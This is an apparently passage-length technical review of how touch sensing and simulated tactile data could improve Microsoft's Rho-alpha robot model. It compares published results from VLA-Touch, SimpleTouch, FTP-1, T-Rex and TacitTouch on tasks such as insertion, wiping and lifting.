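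Another option is to leave the original VLA unchanged. In *VLA-Touch*, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2025) added a separate controller that adjusts the VLA's planned movements using touch readings, and they report more precise execution. This approach could suit the open Rho models because users would not have to retrain the main network to add touch.

### Can Rho-alpha regulate force?

Touch sensing alone does not give a robot control over force, and Microsoft did not claim that it does. In January, the company wrote that extra senses "can enable Rho-alpha to adjust a robot's course of action during operation", which could describe either backing off from a jammed plug or holding a steady pressure.

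Rho-alpha could regulate force to some extent even if its action expert outputs only positions. The action expert receives the fingertip forces, so it could learn to close the gripper further when the grip weakens, or to move its target deeper when the push is too light. It would make these corrections only as often as it produced new movements. Controlling the push would also require sensors that measure shear, or a sensor in the wrist, and Microsoft has not said whether the robot had either.

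The model would need demonstrations in which the movements depend on force. Huang and colleagues note that people who steer a robot remotely usually cannot feel its contact with objects, so their demonstrations may not teach a model to use touch. They therefore used a handheld gripper, which let demonstrators feel the contact directly. An operator using an ordinary 3D mouse, the device Microsoft mentions for corrections, feels the mouse's resistance, not the load on the plug.

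Microsoft published no force measurements with its January videos, so whether Rho-alpha regulated force is unknown. Researchers could test this by having the robot press on a scale, then raising or lowering the scale by a few millimetres without changing what the cameras show. With impedance control alone and a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, moving the scale 2 millimetres would change the force by 1 newton. If Rho-alpha uses touch to regulate force, the change should be smaller, and should rise to about 1 newton when the researchers blank out the touch readings.

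The open Rho models have room for force as both an input and an output. Two wrist sensors produce 12 numbers, and the proprioception list probably has 12 free places. Bagaria and colleagues note that the spare output places can hold "auxiliary controls". A target force along three axes and a target grip force would take up four places per arm, or eight in total.

Using those places would be only the first step. Putting raw readings in the proprioception list resembles the approach used in the version of π0 that gained just 2.9 points in the main ForceVLA test. A target force would have no effect unless the user also replaced the robot's controller with one that tracks force. The model could learn sensible targets only from demonstrations that include force measurements.

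## Simulated training data for touch

Few robot datasets record touch, so Microsoft trained Rho-alpha partly on simulated data. A simulator calculates how a virtual robot and the objects around it would move, and what the robot's cameras and sensors would measure. This lets it produce training examples without a physical robot.

### Why recordings of touch are scarce

Vision-language models get most of their training data from pictures and text on the internet, but no comparable store of touch readings exists. *Tactile-Guided Robot Learning* (Nazari, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that every touch reading requires physical interaction. Most research robots already have cameras, but a lab that wants touch data has to buy the sensors, fit them and replace their soft surfaces as they wear out.

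Hours of touch data from different sensors also can't simply be combined into one larger dataset, because the readings have so little in common. Yuan and colleagues pooled recordings from 21 kinds of sensor, but still had to train a new input network whenever they moved their model to an unfamiliar one. According to Nazari and colleagues, small manufacturing variations can even make a model trained on one sensor fail on another unit of the same product.

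### The January recipe

Microsoft co-trained Rho-alpha, mixing demonstrations from physical robots, simulated tasks, and "web-scale visual question answering" (questions and answers about pictures) in one training run. The physical demonstrations came from commercial and openly available datasets. Only the physical and simulated robot data could include touch, and Microsoft did not say how much of either did.

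The September training also included questions about pictures, to preserve the backbone's existing knowledge. Bagaria and colleagues tested how much these questions helped. After 20,000 steps of task training, a version pretrained only on robot data succeeded in 55.8% of RoboEval trials, while a version also pretrained on the questions succeeded in 62.3%. After 40,000 steps the gap was smaller, with success rates of 65.2% and 67.3%.

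Microsoft produced the simulated part of the training data with reinforcement learning in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, a robot simulator. In reinforcement learning, a model learns without human demonstrations by trying movements and gradually favouring those that receive higher numerical rewards. Abhishek Gupta of the University of Washington, quoted in Microsoft's announcement, said there were many settings where "teleoperation is impractical or impossible".

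### Training from many starting states

Microsoft did not name its reinforcement learning method in January. It may have been OmniReset or something close to it. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) describes OmniReset. Gupta and Kolobov are among the paper's co-authors, and the September team used a similar method.

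OmniReset addresses a basic weakness of reinforcement learning, that a model learns little until it succeeds by chance. If random movements have a 1-in-100 chance of completing each of three stages (grasping a peg, carrying it to a hole and pushing it in), a robot that always starts with the peg on the table would succeed about once in a million attempts. Starting with the peg already at the hole would raise that to about once in a hundred.

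The software therefore starts the virtual robot in many situations. The object may be on the table with the gripper elsewhere in the workspace, the gripper may be right beside the object or already holding it in the air, or the object may be partly in place. To create these states, the software first calculates 1,000 ways of grasping the object. It then puts the object in its final position and knocks it loose with small random forces, which produces a range of half-finished assemblies.

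Training draws on all these states from the beginning, in no particular order. The model learns to finish the task from nearby states first and more distant ones later, although nobody programs that sequence. The same reward formula works for every task. In the drawer task, the model learned to flip the drawer over and push it into the cabinet without holding it firmly.

This first model receives the exact positions of all the objects, which a real robot doesn't know. Yin and colleagues therefore recorded 80,000 of its runs and trained a second model to produce the same movements from three camera views. They ran the second model on a UR7e arm with a two-fingered Robotiq gripper and no touch sensors, without any training on the physical robot.

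| Task | Runs | Success | Success on first try | Model trained on 100 real demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 41 | 85% | 22% | 2% |
| Screw in a table leg | 55 | 56% | 44% | 2% |
| Insert a drawer | 52 | 15% | 6% | 2% |

The success rates are based on a lenient standard, because a run failed only if a person had to step in. The robot could drop the peg and pick it up again, and usually did. The last column compares 100 real demonstrations with 80,000 simulated ones, so it shows the effect of using a large amount of easily generated data, not that one simulated demonstration is as useful as one real one.

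The camera-based model succeeded in 84% of drawer runs in simulation but only 15% in reality. Yin and colleagues attribute failures of this kind to small errors in how the simulated arm follows its commands, which matter a great deal when the robot flips a drawer. Some versions also learned to straighten a peg by pushing it against the back of the hole, which often failed on the real robot because the simulated contact was slightly wrong. Simulated touch would not solve the contact problem by itself, since the simulator would calculate the touch readings from the same faulty contact.

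### From simulated contact to a touch reading

OmniReset produces movements but no touch readings. *TacSL* (Akinola, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes software that runs inside NVIDIA's Isaac simulator and adds touch readings for gel sensors such as GelSight.

The first step is the contact itself. Calculating exactly how a gel deforms is slow, so TacSL treats the gel and the object as rigid bodies that may overlap a little. At each point of contact, a spring and a damper push them apart with a force of

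f = max(κd + cv, 0),

where d is the depth of the overlap, v the speed at which the object is sinking in, κ the stiffness and c the damping. Suppose a peg touches the gel at four points, each with a stiffness of 250 newtons per metre. Once the peg has stopped moving, an overlap of 1 millimetre gives a force of 4 × 250 × 0.001 = 1 newton.

Akinola and colleagues chose the stiffness κ by placing weights of 110 to 220 grams on a real sensor and a simulated one, and adjusting κ until the imprints covered roughly the same area. A stiffness of 200 suited the narrower weights and 300 the wider ones, so the software picks a random value between 150 and 350 during training.

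Next, a virtual camera inside the sensor measures how far away each part of the object is, which gives a depth image of the imprint. TacSL uses a calibrated table to convert this image into the colours a real sensor would show, because simulating the sensor's coloured lights and translucent gel would be difficult.

TacSL can also calculate a map of forces. It spreads points across the gel and works out the overlap at each one, which gives the normal force. The shear force at a point is

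shear = min(kₜ × sliding speed, μ × normal force),

where kₜ is a friction stiffness and the second term is the limit set by Coulomb's friction law. The formula has an odd consequence. An object at rest against the gel has a sliding speed of zero, so it produces no shear. On a real robot, an object held still in the air puts shear on the fingers all the time, because they carry its weight.

The main advantage of these shortcuts is speed. TacSL generates 1,631 touch images per second when running 512 copies of the scene in parallel on one graphics processor, compared with about 7 for an earlier simulator on a single processor core. It would take about 27 real sensors, each recording 60 images per second, to match that rate.

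Akinola and colleagues used the images to train a robot to stand a peg upright on a flat surface and to insert one into a socket. The peg started at an unknown angle in the gripper. As with OmniReset, a model with perfect information learned the task first, and a second model learned to imitate it from realistic sensor data. The table gives the second model's success rates in simulation, using one of the training methods they compared:

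| Input | Stand the peg upright | Insert the peg |
|---|---|---|
| Arm position and a rough socket position | 41% | 5% |
| The same, plus touch images | 99% | 91% |
| The same, plus a wrist camera | 100% | 97% |
| The same, plus both | 99% | 93% |

Adding touch improved the results of a robot without vision from 5% to 91%, but a wrist camera did at least as well. Rho-alpha already had camera images, so adding touch would probably have helped it much less.

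On a physical robot, Akinola and colleagues tested only the versions with touch images, again without any real-world training. A model trained on plain simulated images stood the peg upright in 27% of 81 attempts. Randomly changing the colours, position and zoom of the training images raised this to 88%, and also subtracting a picture of the untouched gel from each image raised it to 91%. The robot inserted the peg in 67 of 81 attempts, though the socket was 5 millimetres wider than the peg, a much looser fit than a power plug has.

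### How realistic does simulated touch need to be?

The simulation can be fairly crude, according to Kolobov. "We actually don't rely on the sim-to-real gap being small," he told TechTalks, referring to the difference between simulation and reality. Microsoft did "only conventional data augmentation", meaning random changes to the training data. He said simulation gives the model "a rough prior idea" of what touch and force feedback look like and how they can be useful.

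The peg example shows why this could work. An overlap of 1 millimetre produces between 0.6 and 1.4 newtons as the stiffness varies from 150 to 350, so a model that learned to stop at exactly 1 newton would often stop too early or too late on a real robot. Learning to back off when the force climbs and the plug stops advancing would work across the whole range. Physical demonstrations could then teach the model the correct amounts of force.

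The published evidence supports part of this. The increase from 27% to 88% in the peg test came from random changes to the images, not from a more realistic simulator. Akinola and colleagues found that colours differed between the two real sensors on one gripper, as well as between simulated and real sensors, so matching a single sensor perfectly would have been of limited use. Xiang and colleagues add that the gap between simulation and reality can be small when a task depends mainly on the shape of the contact.

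But most methods that tolerate an unrealistic picture still match something simpler. *TacSL* matched the size of the imprint. *Factorized Tactile Representation and Control for Sim-to-Real Manipulation* (2026) reduces touch to the normal force and the area of contact, and calibrates each cell of a real capacitive sensor to give the same quantities. *TactileLab* (2026) converts pairs of real touch images into a map of movement across the gel, the same form of data the robot learned from in simulation. *Tactile Sim2Real without Tactile Simulation via Bottlenecked Latent Reconstruction* (2026) goes furthest by training with an idealised sensor and then translating real readings to match it. It reports success rates of 85% to 97.5% with two different real sensors.

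These robots had to work without any real-world practice, a harder test than Rho-alpha faced. Nazari and colleagues describe VT-Refine, which is more like Rho-alpha. It starts from real demonstrations, then uses simulated touch to discover corrections that the demonstrations lack. They conclude that simulation is most promising when combined with physical data.

The weak point in Kolobov's argument is the supply of physical data. Real demonstrations can correct what a model first learned from crude simulation only if enough of them include touch, and Microsoft turned to simulation because so few do. Some errors would also need more correction than others. For example, a model trained on TacSL's force maps could learn that shear always means sliding, and then tighten its grip on an object that was already secure. Rho-alpha's fingertip forces may have been easier to simulate than gel images,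 but Microsoft has not said how it calculated them.

TechTalks wrote that training in simulation lets the model adapt with "significantly less real-world data". No published result isolates the value of simulated touch for Rho-alpha, so that saving is unconfirmed. Microsoft could measure that value by training two copies on the same simulated movements, with the simulated touch readings blanked out for one, and then giving both the same real demonstrations with touch.

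### What simulation contributed in September

For the September release, Bagaria and colleagues added about 36 hours of simulated trajectories to the roughly 260 hours of physical demonstrations for the UR AI Trainer. They kept only successful runs. The simulated data makes up about 12% of the total and covers five tasks: stacking cubes, placing objects with the left or right arm, and inserting objects with the left or right arm. The placement tasks use ten everyday objects in more than 80 combinations of object and destination.

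The simulated runs were meant to give the model more training in precise contact and placement. It learned from them using the same three camera views as on the physical robot, without touch readings. The simulation randomly varied the colours of the objects and the positions and focal lengths of the cameras.

Four of the five tasks are designed for a single arm. Yin and colleagues had left open whether OmniReset would work for objects that need two hands, because stable two-handed grasps are harder to find in advance. The simulated data may therefore have done little to improve the coordination needed for tasks such as toolbox packing.

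Bagaria and colleagues do not report a version of the model trained without the simulated runs, so the value of those runs is unknown even for a camera-based robot. In their plans for touch, they name OmniReset and TacSL as methods that could help. The two would complement each other, with OmniReset supplying the movements and TacSL the corresponding touch readings, but Microsoft has not published a model trained on that combination.

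## Tests of touch in comparable robot models

Microsoft has published no comparison of Rho-alpha with and without touch. The closest evidence comes from developers' tests of touch in four other models: VLA-Touch, SimpleTouch, FTP-1 and T-Rex. The most informative of these tests compare the same model with and without touch readings.

### An early design from 2025

VLA-Touch, which Bi and colleagues published in July 2025, used touch both to plan a task and to correct the robot's movements. The robot was a single Franka arm with a two-fingered Robotiq gripper, a GelSight Mini gel sensor on one finger, an overhead camera, and a wrist camera.

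OpenAI's GPT-4o did the planning by choosing each instruction. With only a camera image, it did no better than guessing at properties such as how hard a mango was. With raw touch images, it judged roughness correctly every time but hardness in only 60% of 20 trials. When another model, Octopi, first described the touch images in words, GPT-4o's accuracy on hardness rose to 75%.

For movement, an existing VLA called RDT planned without touch, and a small added controller adjusted its plan. The controller received images and a very compact touch reading of three numbers, which summed up the force on the gel. Bi and colleagues also ran the controller without touch, making 20 attempts at each task:

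| Task | RDT alone | Controller without touch | Controller with touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a cup without spilling | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| Wipe ink off a plate | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Peel a mango | 6 | 5 | 10 |

The controller succeeded in 32 of 60 attempts with touch and 17 without it. Without touch, it did no better overall than RDT alone, which had 18 successes. If touch made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the controller's two results would arise by chance in about one in 100 such experiments.

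Touch sensing made little difference to picking things up. It helped afterwards, when the robot had to set the cup down at the right moment or keep the peeler pressed against the fruit. Of the ten cup attempts that failed with touch sensing, eight failed before the robot lifted the cup.

Another test covered whole tasks, such as feeling which of two sponges was smoother and then wiping with it. The robot completed 28 of 60 when it used touch for both planning and movement. It completed 16 without touch in planning and 15 without touch in movement.

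The controller ran eight times a second, too slowly to use every reading from the sensor. It also left the main model unchanged, whereas the three later designs build touch into it.

### Adding touch with 50 demonstrations

Touch data are scarce, so it matters whether an existing model can learn to use touch from a few recordings of the target task. *SimpleTouch* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding touch to π0.5 with 50 demonstrations per task.

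Two GelSight Mini sensors, one on each finger of a gripper, supply the touch images. An encoder called T3, which earlier researchers had trained on images from many touch sensors, turns each image into 197 lists of numbers. One list summarises the whole image, and each of the other 196 describes a small patch. The encoder's weights do not change during training.

A new network, the tactile expert, processes these lists separately from the camera images and the instruction. The action expert then uses the output of both the tactile expert and the backbone. In Kolobov's description of Rho-alpha, touch also bypasses the backbone. During training, but not when the robot is working, the tactile expert also predicts the touch readings at ten later moments, which trains it to follow how a contact develops.

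Yang and colleagues ran 100 trials of each of six tasks in UniVTAC, a simulated benchmark with a two-fingered gripper:

| Simulated task | π0.5 without touch | SimpleTouch |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a bottle | 92% | 100% |
| Lift a can | 59% | 68% |
| Put a bottle on a shelf | 31% | 50% |
| Turn and pull out a key | 36% | 62% |
| Insert a test tube into a tilted hole | 25% | 85% |
| Insert a tube into an opening 0.5 mm wider | 64% | 100% |

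When both models replanned equally often, SimpleTouch succeeded in 77.5% of trials on average and π0.5 in 51.2%. The table uses these results. In the paper's main comparison, π0.5 averaged 46.3% because it had to carry out 50 movements before replanning on every task, whereas SimpleTouch replanned after 25 on the two insertion tasks. Replanning as often as SimpleTouch raised π0.5's success at inserting the tube from 34% to 64%.

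The baseline also had a limited view. Four of the six tasks had only one camera, placed roughly above the robot's workspace, and no wrist camera. In the tilted-hole task, which showed the largest gain, the model had to infer from contact which of two directions the hole tilted.

On a physical robot arm, Yang and colleagues ran 20 trials of each of four tasks:

| Physical task | π0.5 without touch | SimpleTouch |
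|---|---|---|
| Sort a mahjong tile by its pattern | 40% | 100% |
| Wipe a board | 45% | 85% |
| Pick up a potato chip | 55% | 70% |
| Insert a USB plug | 10% | 30% |

The mahjong task almost requires touch. The gripper holds one of two kinds of tile, and the robot must put it in the place that matches its pattern. The 40% for π0.5 is about what guessing would produce. On the other three tasks combined, touch raised successes from 22 to 37 in 60 trials, still a larger gain than luck would usually explain.

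How the model received touch made a large difference. On the four simulated tasks other than lifting, success averaged 39.0% without touch, 57.5% when the tactile expert received only the summary of each touch image, and 74.3% when it received all 197 lists. Training the encoder along with the rest of the model lowered the average to 70.5%, perhaps because 50 demonstrations are too few to improve on what the encoder had already learned.

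An encoder made for ordinary video, with no training on touch, still reached 67.8%. These tasks therefore do not require a large collection of touch data, at least when the sensor produces images. After ten demonstrations of the tilted-hole task, the version with touch succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 25% for the version without touch after 50 demonstrations.

### Moving to a new sensor

Bagaria and colleagues say robotics models have made little use of touch partly because sensors have no common standard. FTP-1, which Yuan and colleagues trained on about 3,000 hours of recordings from people and robots, is the most direct test of whether one model can work with different sensors.

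FTP-1 sorts readings by the part of the hand they come from. It has 24 slots for touch readings, including one for each fingertip and several for the forces at the wrist and fingers. A gripper's two fingers use the slots for the thumb and index fingertip, so recordings from human hands can help train a model for grippers. Each kind of sensor has its own small encoder, which converts an image, a pressure grid or a list of forces into a common format. A shared tactile expert then processes the encoded readings and passes its output to the action expert.

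Two laboratories tried FTP-1 with sensors that were absent from its training. One used Xense gel sensors on a Robotiq gripper, and the other used Contactile sensors, which have a grid of sensing points, on a 3D-printed gripper. The model learned each new encoder from 50 or 100 demonstrations of each task. The laboratories ran 20 trials per task:

| Task | Sensor | π0.5, no touch | FTP-1 design without its touch pretraining | FTP-1 |
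|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a toy ring over a peg | Xense | 25% | 5% | 55% |
| Insert a USB plug | Xense | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Wipe a board | Contactile | 20% | 30% | 55% |

FTP-1 succeeded in 28 of 60 trials, and the other two models succeeded in 9 each. When a ring sat off-centre on the peg, FTP-1 slowed down, while π0.5 kept pushing and often failed.

To test whether FTP-1's results came from experience of touch or simply from more robot data, Yuan and colleagues pretrained another copy on the same recordings without the touch readings, and added touch only when it learned the tasks. On the two Xense tasks, this copy averaged about 5%, compared with 42.5% for FTP-1. Experience with other touch sensors evidently helped the model learn to use a new one.

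That check does not show how well a camera-only model would have done with the same extra recordings, because the copy also had to learn touch from scratch. Yuan and colleagues tested a camera-only model of this kind in simulation, on the same six tasks that SimpleTouch later used:

| Model | All six tasks | Without the two lifting tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 49.2% | 31.5% |
| π0.5 after pretraining on the same robot recordings, no touch | 57.0% | 44.0% |
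| FTP-1 | 66.7% | 59.5% |

Extra data without touch accounts for almost half of FTP-1's lead over the original π0.5. Touch is the best explanation for the remaining 10 points, or 15 points if the lifting tasks are excluded.

SimpleTouch outscored FTP-1 on this benchmark, 77.5% to 66.7%, without the 3,000 hours. Part of that lead may come from replanning more often, since SimpleTouch averaged 71.0% when it carried out all 50 movements before replanning on every task. It also used a sensor that already had a good encoder, and Yang and colleagues did not try it with pressure grids or plain force readings. A laboratory with GelSight sensors could reasonably start with SimpleTouch, while one with an unusual sensor has more to gain from FTP-1's broad training.

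The baseline's results also varied between the two papers. In both, π0.5 was tested on the same simulated tasks after 50 demonstrations, but it lifted the can in 72% of trials in one paper and 59% in the other, and put the bottle on the shelf in 16% and 31%, respectively. A difference of 10 points on a single task is therefore weak evidence about whether touch helps.

### Does a faster touch loop help?

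Kolobov eventually wants the action expert to process touch more often than images. T-Rex, which Niu and colleagues published in June 2026, already does this by taking new touch readings after every four movements of a 16-movement plan. If the robot carries out 30 movements a second, the rate at which Niu and colleagues recorded their demonstrations, it can react to touch about every 0.13 seconds instead of every 0.53.

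The robot has two arms with five-fingered hands, and three cameras, one on the head and one on each wrist. Each of the ten fingertips measures forces and torques along three axes and maps how far its surface has been pushed in. The network that handles touch has 620 million parameters, less than half as many as the action expert.

T-Rex learned in three stages. It first trained on 22,889 hours of video from cameras worn by people, without touch data. It then trained on 100 hours of robot recordings that included touch data and covered 22 basic movements, such as pressing, sliding and wiping, with 207 household objects. Finally, it learned each task from about 100 demonstrations.

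Niu and colleagues tested it on 12 tasks with 16 trials each, and gave partial credit for completed steps. A robot that picked up a key and a padlock but never inserted the key would score 30%, so the scores are not the share of trials in which the robot finished the task. On six of the tasks, they also tested versions with parts removed:

| Task | Without touch | Touch, but no faster loop | Full T-Rex |
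|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a page | 76% | 92% | 96% |
| Squeeze toothpaste onto a brush | 39% | 61% | 66% |
| Separate one cup from a stack | 58% | 73% | 78% |
| Open a padlock with a key | 23% | 45% | 47% |
| Slide one card out of a sleeve | 34% | 59% | 70% |
| Screw in a light bulb | 20% | 30% | 35% |
| Average | 42% | 60% | 65% |

Touch added 18 points without the faster loop and 23 with it, and the loop improved the score on every task. This suggests that, for a model like Rho-alpha, having touch matters more than reading it quickly, and that faster reading probably helps most with sliding contacts such as the card.

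SimpleTouch provides a second test of speed, in which Yang and colleagues ran the same trained model at two replanning rates. In the tilted-hole task, replanning after 25 movements instead of 50 raised success from 58% to 85%. The improvement came from more up-to-date touch readings rather than newer camera images, since π0.5 without touch stayed at about 25% at both rates.

Replanning more often worsened performance on other tasks. Success at lifting the can fell from 68% to 42%, probably because each new plan interrupted a movement that was going well. A separate touch loop like the one in T-Rex avoids much of this problem because it revises the existing plan instead of starting a new one.

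Some uses of touch work even when the robot reads its sensors infrequently. For most tasks on the physical robot, SimpleTouch carried out 50 movements between touch readings, at 20 movements per second, so it read touch only once every 2.5 seconds. That was frequent enough to identify a mahjong tile or to notice that an eraser had lost contact with a board. It may have been too slow for the USB plug, which went in only 30% of the time.

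T-Rex still failed in ways that touch might have prevented. In some trials, the key slipped from its fingers or the hand squeezed out too much toothpaste. In others, the bulb hit its socket because the arm moved too fast and the alignment was poor, or the robot kept an egg intact but missed its place in the tray. Niu and colleagues also report that the sensors' calibration drifts and their surfaces can distort.

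### When touch makes a model worse

Adding touch data carelessly can make a model perform worse. When Niu and colleagues appended the forces and torques from all ten fingertips to π0.5's list of arm and hand positions, its average score on the 12 tasks fell from 17% to 6%.

A user of the open Rho models might try the same approach first, because it requires no new network. The test was hard because π0.5 had to learn to use 60 unfamiliar numbers from about 100 demonstrations, and it was already struggling to control five-fingered hands. Adding twelve numbers for a pair of grippers might reduce performance less. Still, the result is consistent with the ForceVLA experiments, in which raw force readings raised success only slightly on average and sometimes lowered it.

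Yuan and colleagues found something similar when they adapted the design of Tactile-VLA, which sends touch data through the backbone. On physical robots with five-fingered hands, the adapted model succeeded in 36% of trials on average, compared with about 45% for π0.5 without touch and 62.5% for FTP-1. The robot's movements tended to become unstable when the contact changed.

Routing touch data around the backbone is not enough by itself. The FTP-1 design also does this, but without touch pretraining it averaged about 42% on the same robots, slightly less than π0.5. In simulation, this version of FTP-1 reached 45.2%, while SimpleTouch reached 77.5% with the same T3 encoder, a similar tactile expert and the same 50 demonstrations. SimpleTouch froze the encoder, kept the detail of each touch image and learned to predict later readings, whereas the FTP-1 version did none of these.

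A negative result for one design is poor evidence that touch is useless, but it does show that a model can have touch sensors and gain nothing from them. The presence of sensors on Microsoft's robot therefore does not by itself suggest that they improved its performance.

### Which tasks gain the most

The table below shows the closest available comparison for each model. The percentages are not comparable between rows because the tasks differ and T-Rex's scores include partial credit.

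| Model | Touch sensors | Version without touch | Trials per version | Without touch | With touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Touch | One gel sensor on a gripper | Same controller, touch removed | 60 | 28% | 53% |
| SimpleTouch | Two gel sensors on a gripper, simulated | π0.5 with equal replanning | 600 | 51% | 78% |
| FTP-1 | Two gel sensors on a gripper, simulated | π0.5 with the same robot recordings | 600 | 57% | 67% |
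| T-Rex | Ten fingertip sensors on two hands | Same model, touch removed | 96 | 42% | 65% |

All four comparisons favour touch, though the developers of each model chose the tasks and usually chose ones in which contact matters.

In simulation, the largest gains were in tight insertions, where a small contact force can reveal which way a part is misaligned. Wiping also improved consistently, by 25 points for VLA-Touch, 40 for SimpleTouch and 35 for FTP-1, although FTP-1 also had more training data than its baseline. In wiping, the robot has to keep pressing while it moves, and an eraser touching the board looks almost the same on camera as one hovering just above it.

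Touch added little or nothing to lifting. FTP-1 and π0.5 both lifted the bottle in 97% of trials, and FTP-1 did slightly worse with the can. These objects are rigid and in plain view, so a firm grip works without any measurement of force. The potato chip result suggests that touch helps more with fragile objects, but the gain of 3 successes in 20 trials could be luck.

Robots with touch inserted a USB plug more often than π0.5 did, but they were still unreliable. Across the tests of SimpleTouch and FTP-1, they succeeded in 12 of 40 trials, while π0.5 succeeded twice. Touch can reveal that the plug has missed, but the model also needs to have learned the small movements that correct the miss, and 50 or 100 demonstrations may contain few examples of them.

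The baselines range from weak to fairly strong. π0.5 works well on grippers, but it scored only 17% on T-Rex's five-fingered hands, so beating it there means little. EgoScale, which also learned from human video, is a better baseline at 35%. T-Rex without touch is stronger still. It scored about 6 points more than EgoScale on the six tasks in the ablation, so touch explains roughly 24 of the 29 points by which the full model leads EgoScale.

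### The case for cameras alone

A robot without touch sensors is cheaper and easier to maintain, and several changes that don't involve touch can also improve its performance on contact tasks. In Yuan and colleagues' simulation, more robot data raised π0.5's success rate from 49% to 57%. More frequent replanning nearly doubled its success with the tube. Rho's plug results show that training on a particular robot and a few human corrections can greatly improve a camera-based model's performance.

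The most serious challenge comes from TacitTouch, a model that uses touch during training but not when it controls the robot. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), the group that built SimpleTouch, describe it in *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation*.

SimpleTouch serves as a teacher. The student has the same design as π0.5 and receives only images, the instruction and proprioception. Both models get the same partly denoised movement, x, at the same stage of flow matching, t. Training then reduces the difference

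‖v_student(x, t | images) − v_teacher(x, t | images, touch)‖²,

where v is the velocity that each action expert predicts. The student also learns to match the teacher's internal calculations and to reproduce the recorded demonstrations. It can thereby pick up visual signs of contact, such as a slight tilt of a plug, that the demonstrations alone might not teach it to use.

Yang and colleagues tested TacitTouch on a physical Franka arm with a camera on the wrist, running 20 trials per task:

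| Task | π0.5, no touch | TacitTouch, touch in training only | SimpleTouch, live touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort balls | 75% | 80% | 100% |
| Insert a USB plug | 5% | 25% | 25% |
| Wipe a board | 65% | 85% | 90% |
| Move potato chips | 55% | 100% | 90% |
| Average | 50% | 72.5% | 76.25% |

The student recovered most of the benefit. Overall, it trailed its teacher by only 3 successes in 80 trials, which could easily be chance. On simulated tasks, π0.5 averaged 61.5%, TacitTouch 77.5% and SimpleTouch 79.5%.

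These results weaken the case for putting touch sensors on every robot, but someone still has to fit them to at least one robot, record demonstrations and train a teacher model that uses touch well. Microsoft could use this method to benefit from its touch experiments while releasing a model for ordinary grippers. There is no evidence that it trained Rho this way.

SimpleTouch, which uses live touch, was also more robust than TacitTouch when the camera view got worse. When Yang and colleagues halved the brightness of the images on the physical robot, SimpleTouch fell by 2.5 points to 73.75% and TacitTouch by about 6 points to 66.25%. In simulation, with the cameras turned away from their usual angle, SimpleTouch scored 65.0% and TacitTouch 58.5%. Training cannot help a camera-only model distinguish situations that look identical but need different movements, such as the mahjong tiles, which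 TacitTouch's tests did not include.

A wrist camera does not seem to replace touch either. The first SimpleTouch tests on a physical robot used a wrist camera only for the wiping task. In those tests, touch raised the total for wiping, handling chips and inserting a USB plug from 22 to 37 successes in 60 trials. On similar tasks that all used a wrist camera, touch raised the total from 25 to 41. The gain was no smaller with the camera, though the comparison is rough because the robots and task details differed.

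However, both physical robots used only one camera for each task. Rho-alpha has three views. T-Rex also has three, and touch still raised its score by 23 points, but its hands make more delicate finger movements than a gripper can, and its fingers hide more of the object. None of the four projects tested a two-fingered robot with three good views, robot-specific training and human corrections. Such a robot would be the strongest camera-only comparison, and adding touch might improve its results much less.

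### What carries over to two-fingered grippers

Microsoft's September robots have two-fingered grippers, and most of Rho-alpha's training data came from similar grippers. VLA-Touch and SimpleTouch used them throughout, and FTP-1 used them in its simulated tests and those with new sensors. Their gains in wiping and insertion are therefore the most relevant to Microsoft. With only two contact patches, a gripper cannot roll a key between its fingers or feel around an object as a hand can, so T-Rex's results on individual tasks are weak evidence of what Rho-alpha could do.

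T-Rex's results on the form of the touch data should apply better to Rho-alpha. It scored 59% on the six tasks with force readings alone, 65% with force readings and maps of the fingertip surface, and 42% with neither. VLA-Touch improved a gripper's movements with just three force numbers. If Rho-alpha received simple fingertip forces, as Kolobov's remarks suggest, it could still have benefited from them.

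Detailed touch images are more useful when a task depends on the shape or angle of the held object. In SimpleTouch, keeping the full image instead of a summary helped most with the two insertions and with putting the bottle on the shelf. A few force values might not be enough when a plug has turned in the grip.

The training lessons also apply to grippers. A model needs a touch pathway that does not disrupt its existing skills, and either a good ready-made encoder or training on data from many sensors. T-Rex scored 65% with its full training, but 45% when it skipped the 100 hours of robot recordings and learned touch only from the task demonstrations. Those recordings also taught it to control the robot, so touch does not account for the whole difference, but the result supports adding touch during robot-specific midtraining.

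All the two-fingered robots in these tests worked with a single arm, and the two-armed robots in the tests of T-Rex and FTP-1 had five-fingered hands. None of the experiments therefore measured whether fingertip sensors help two grippers share a load or stop pulling against each other in tasks such as packing a toolbox.
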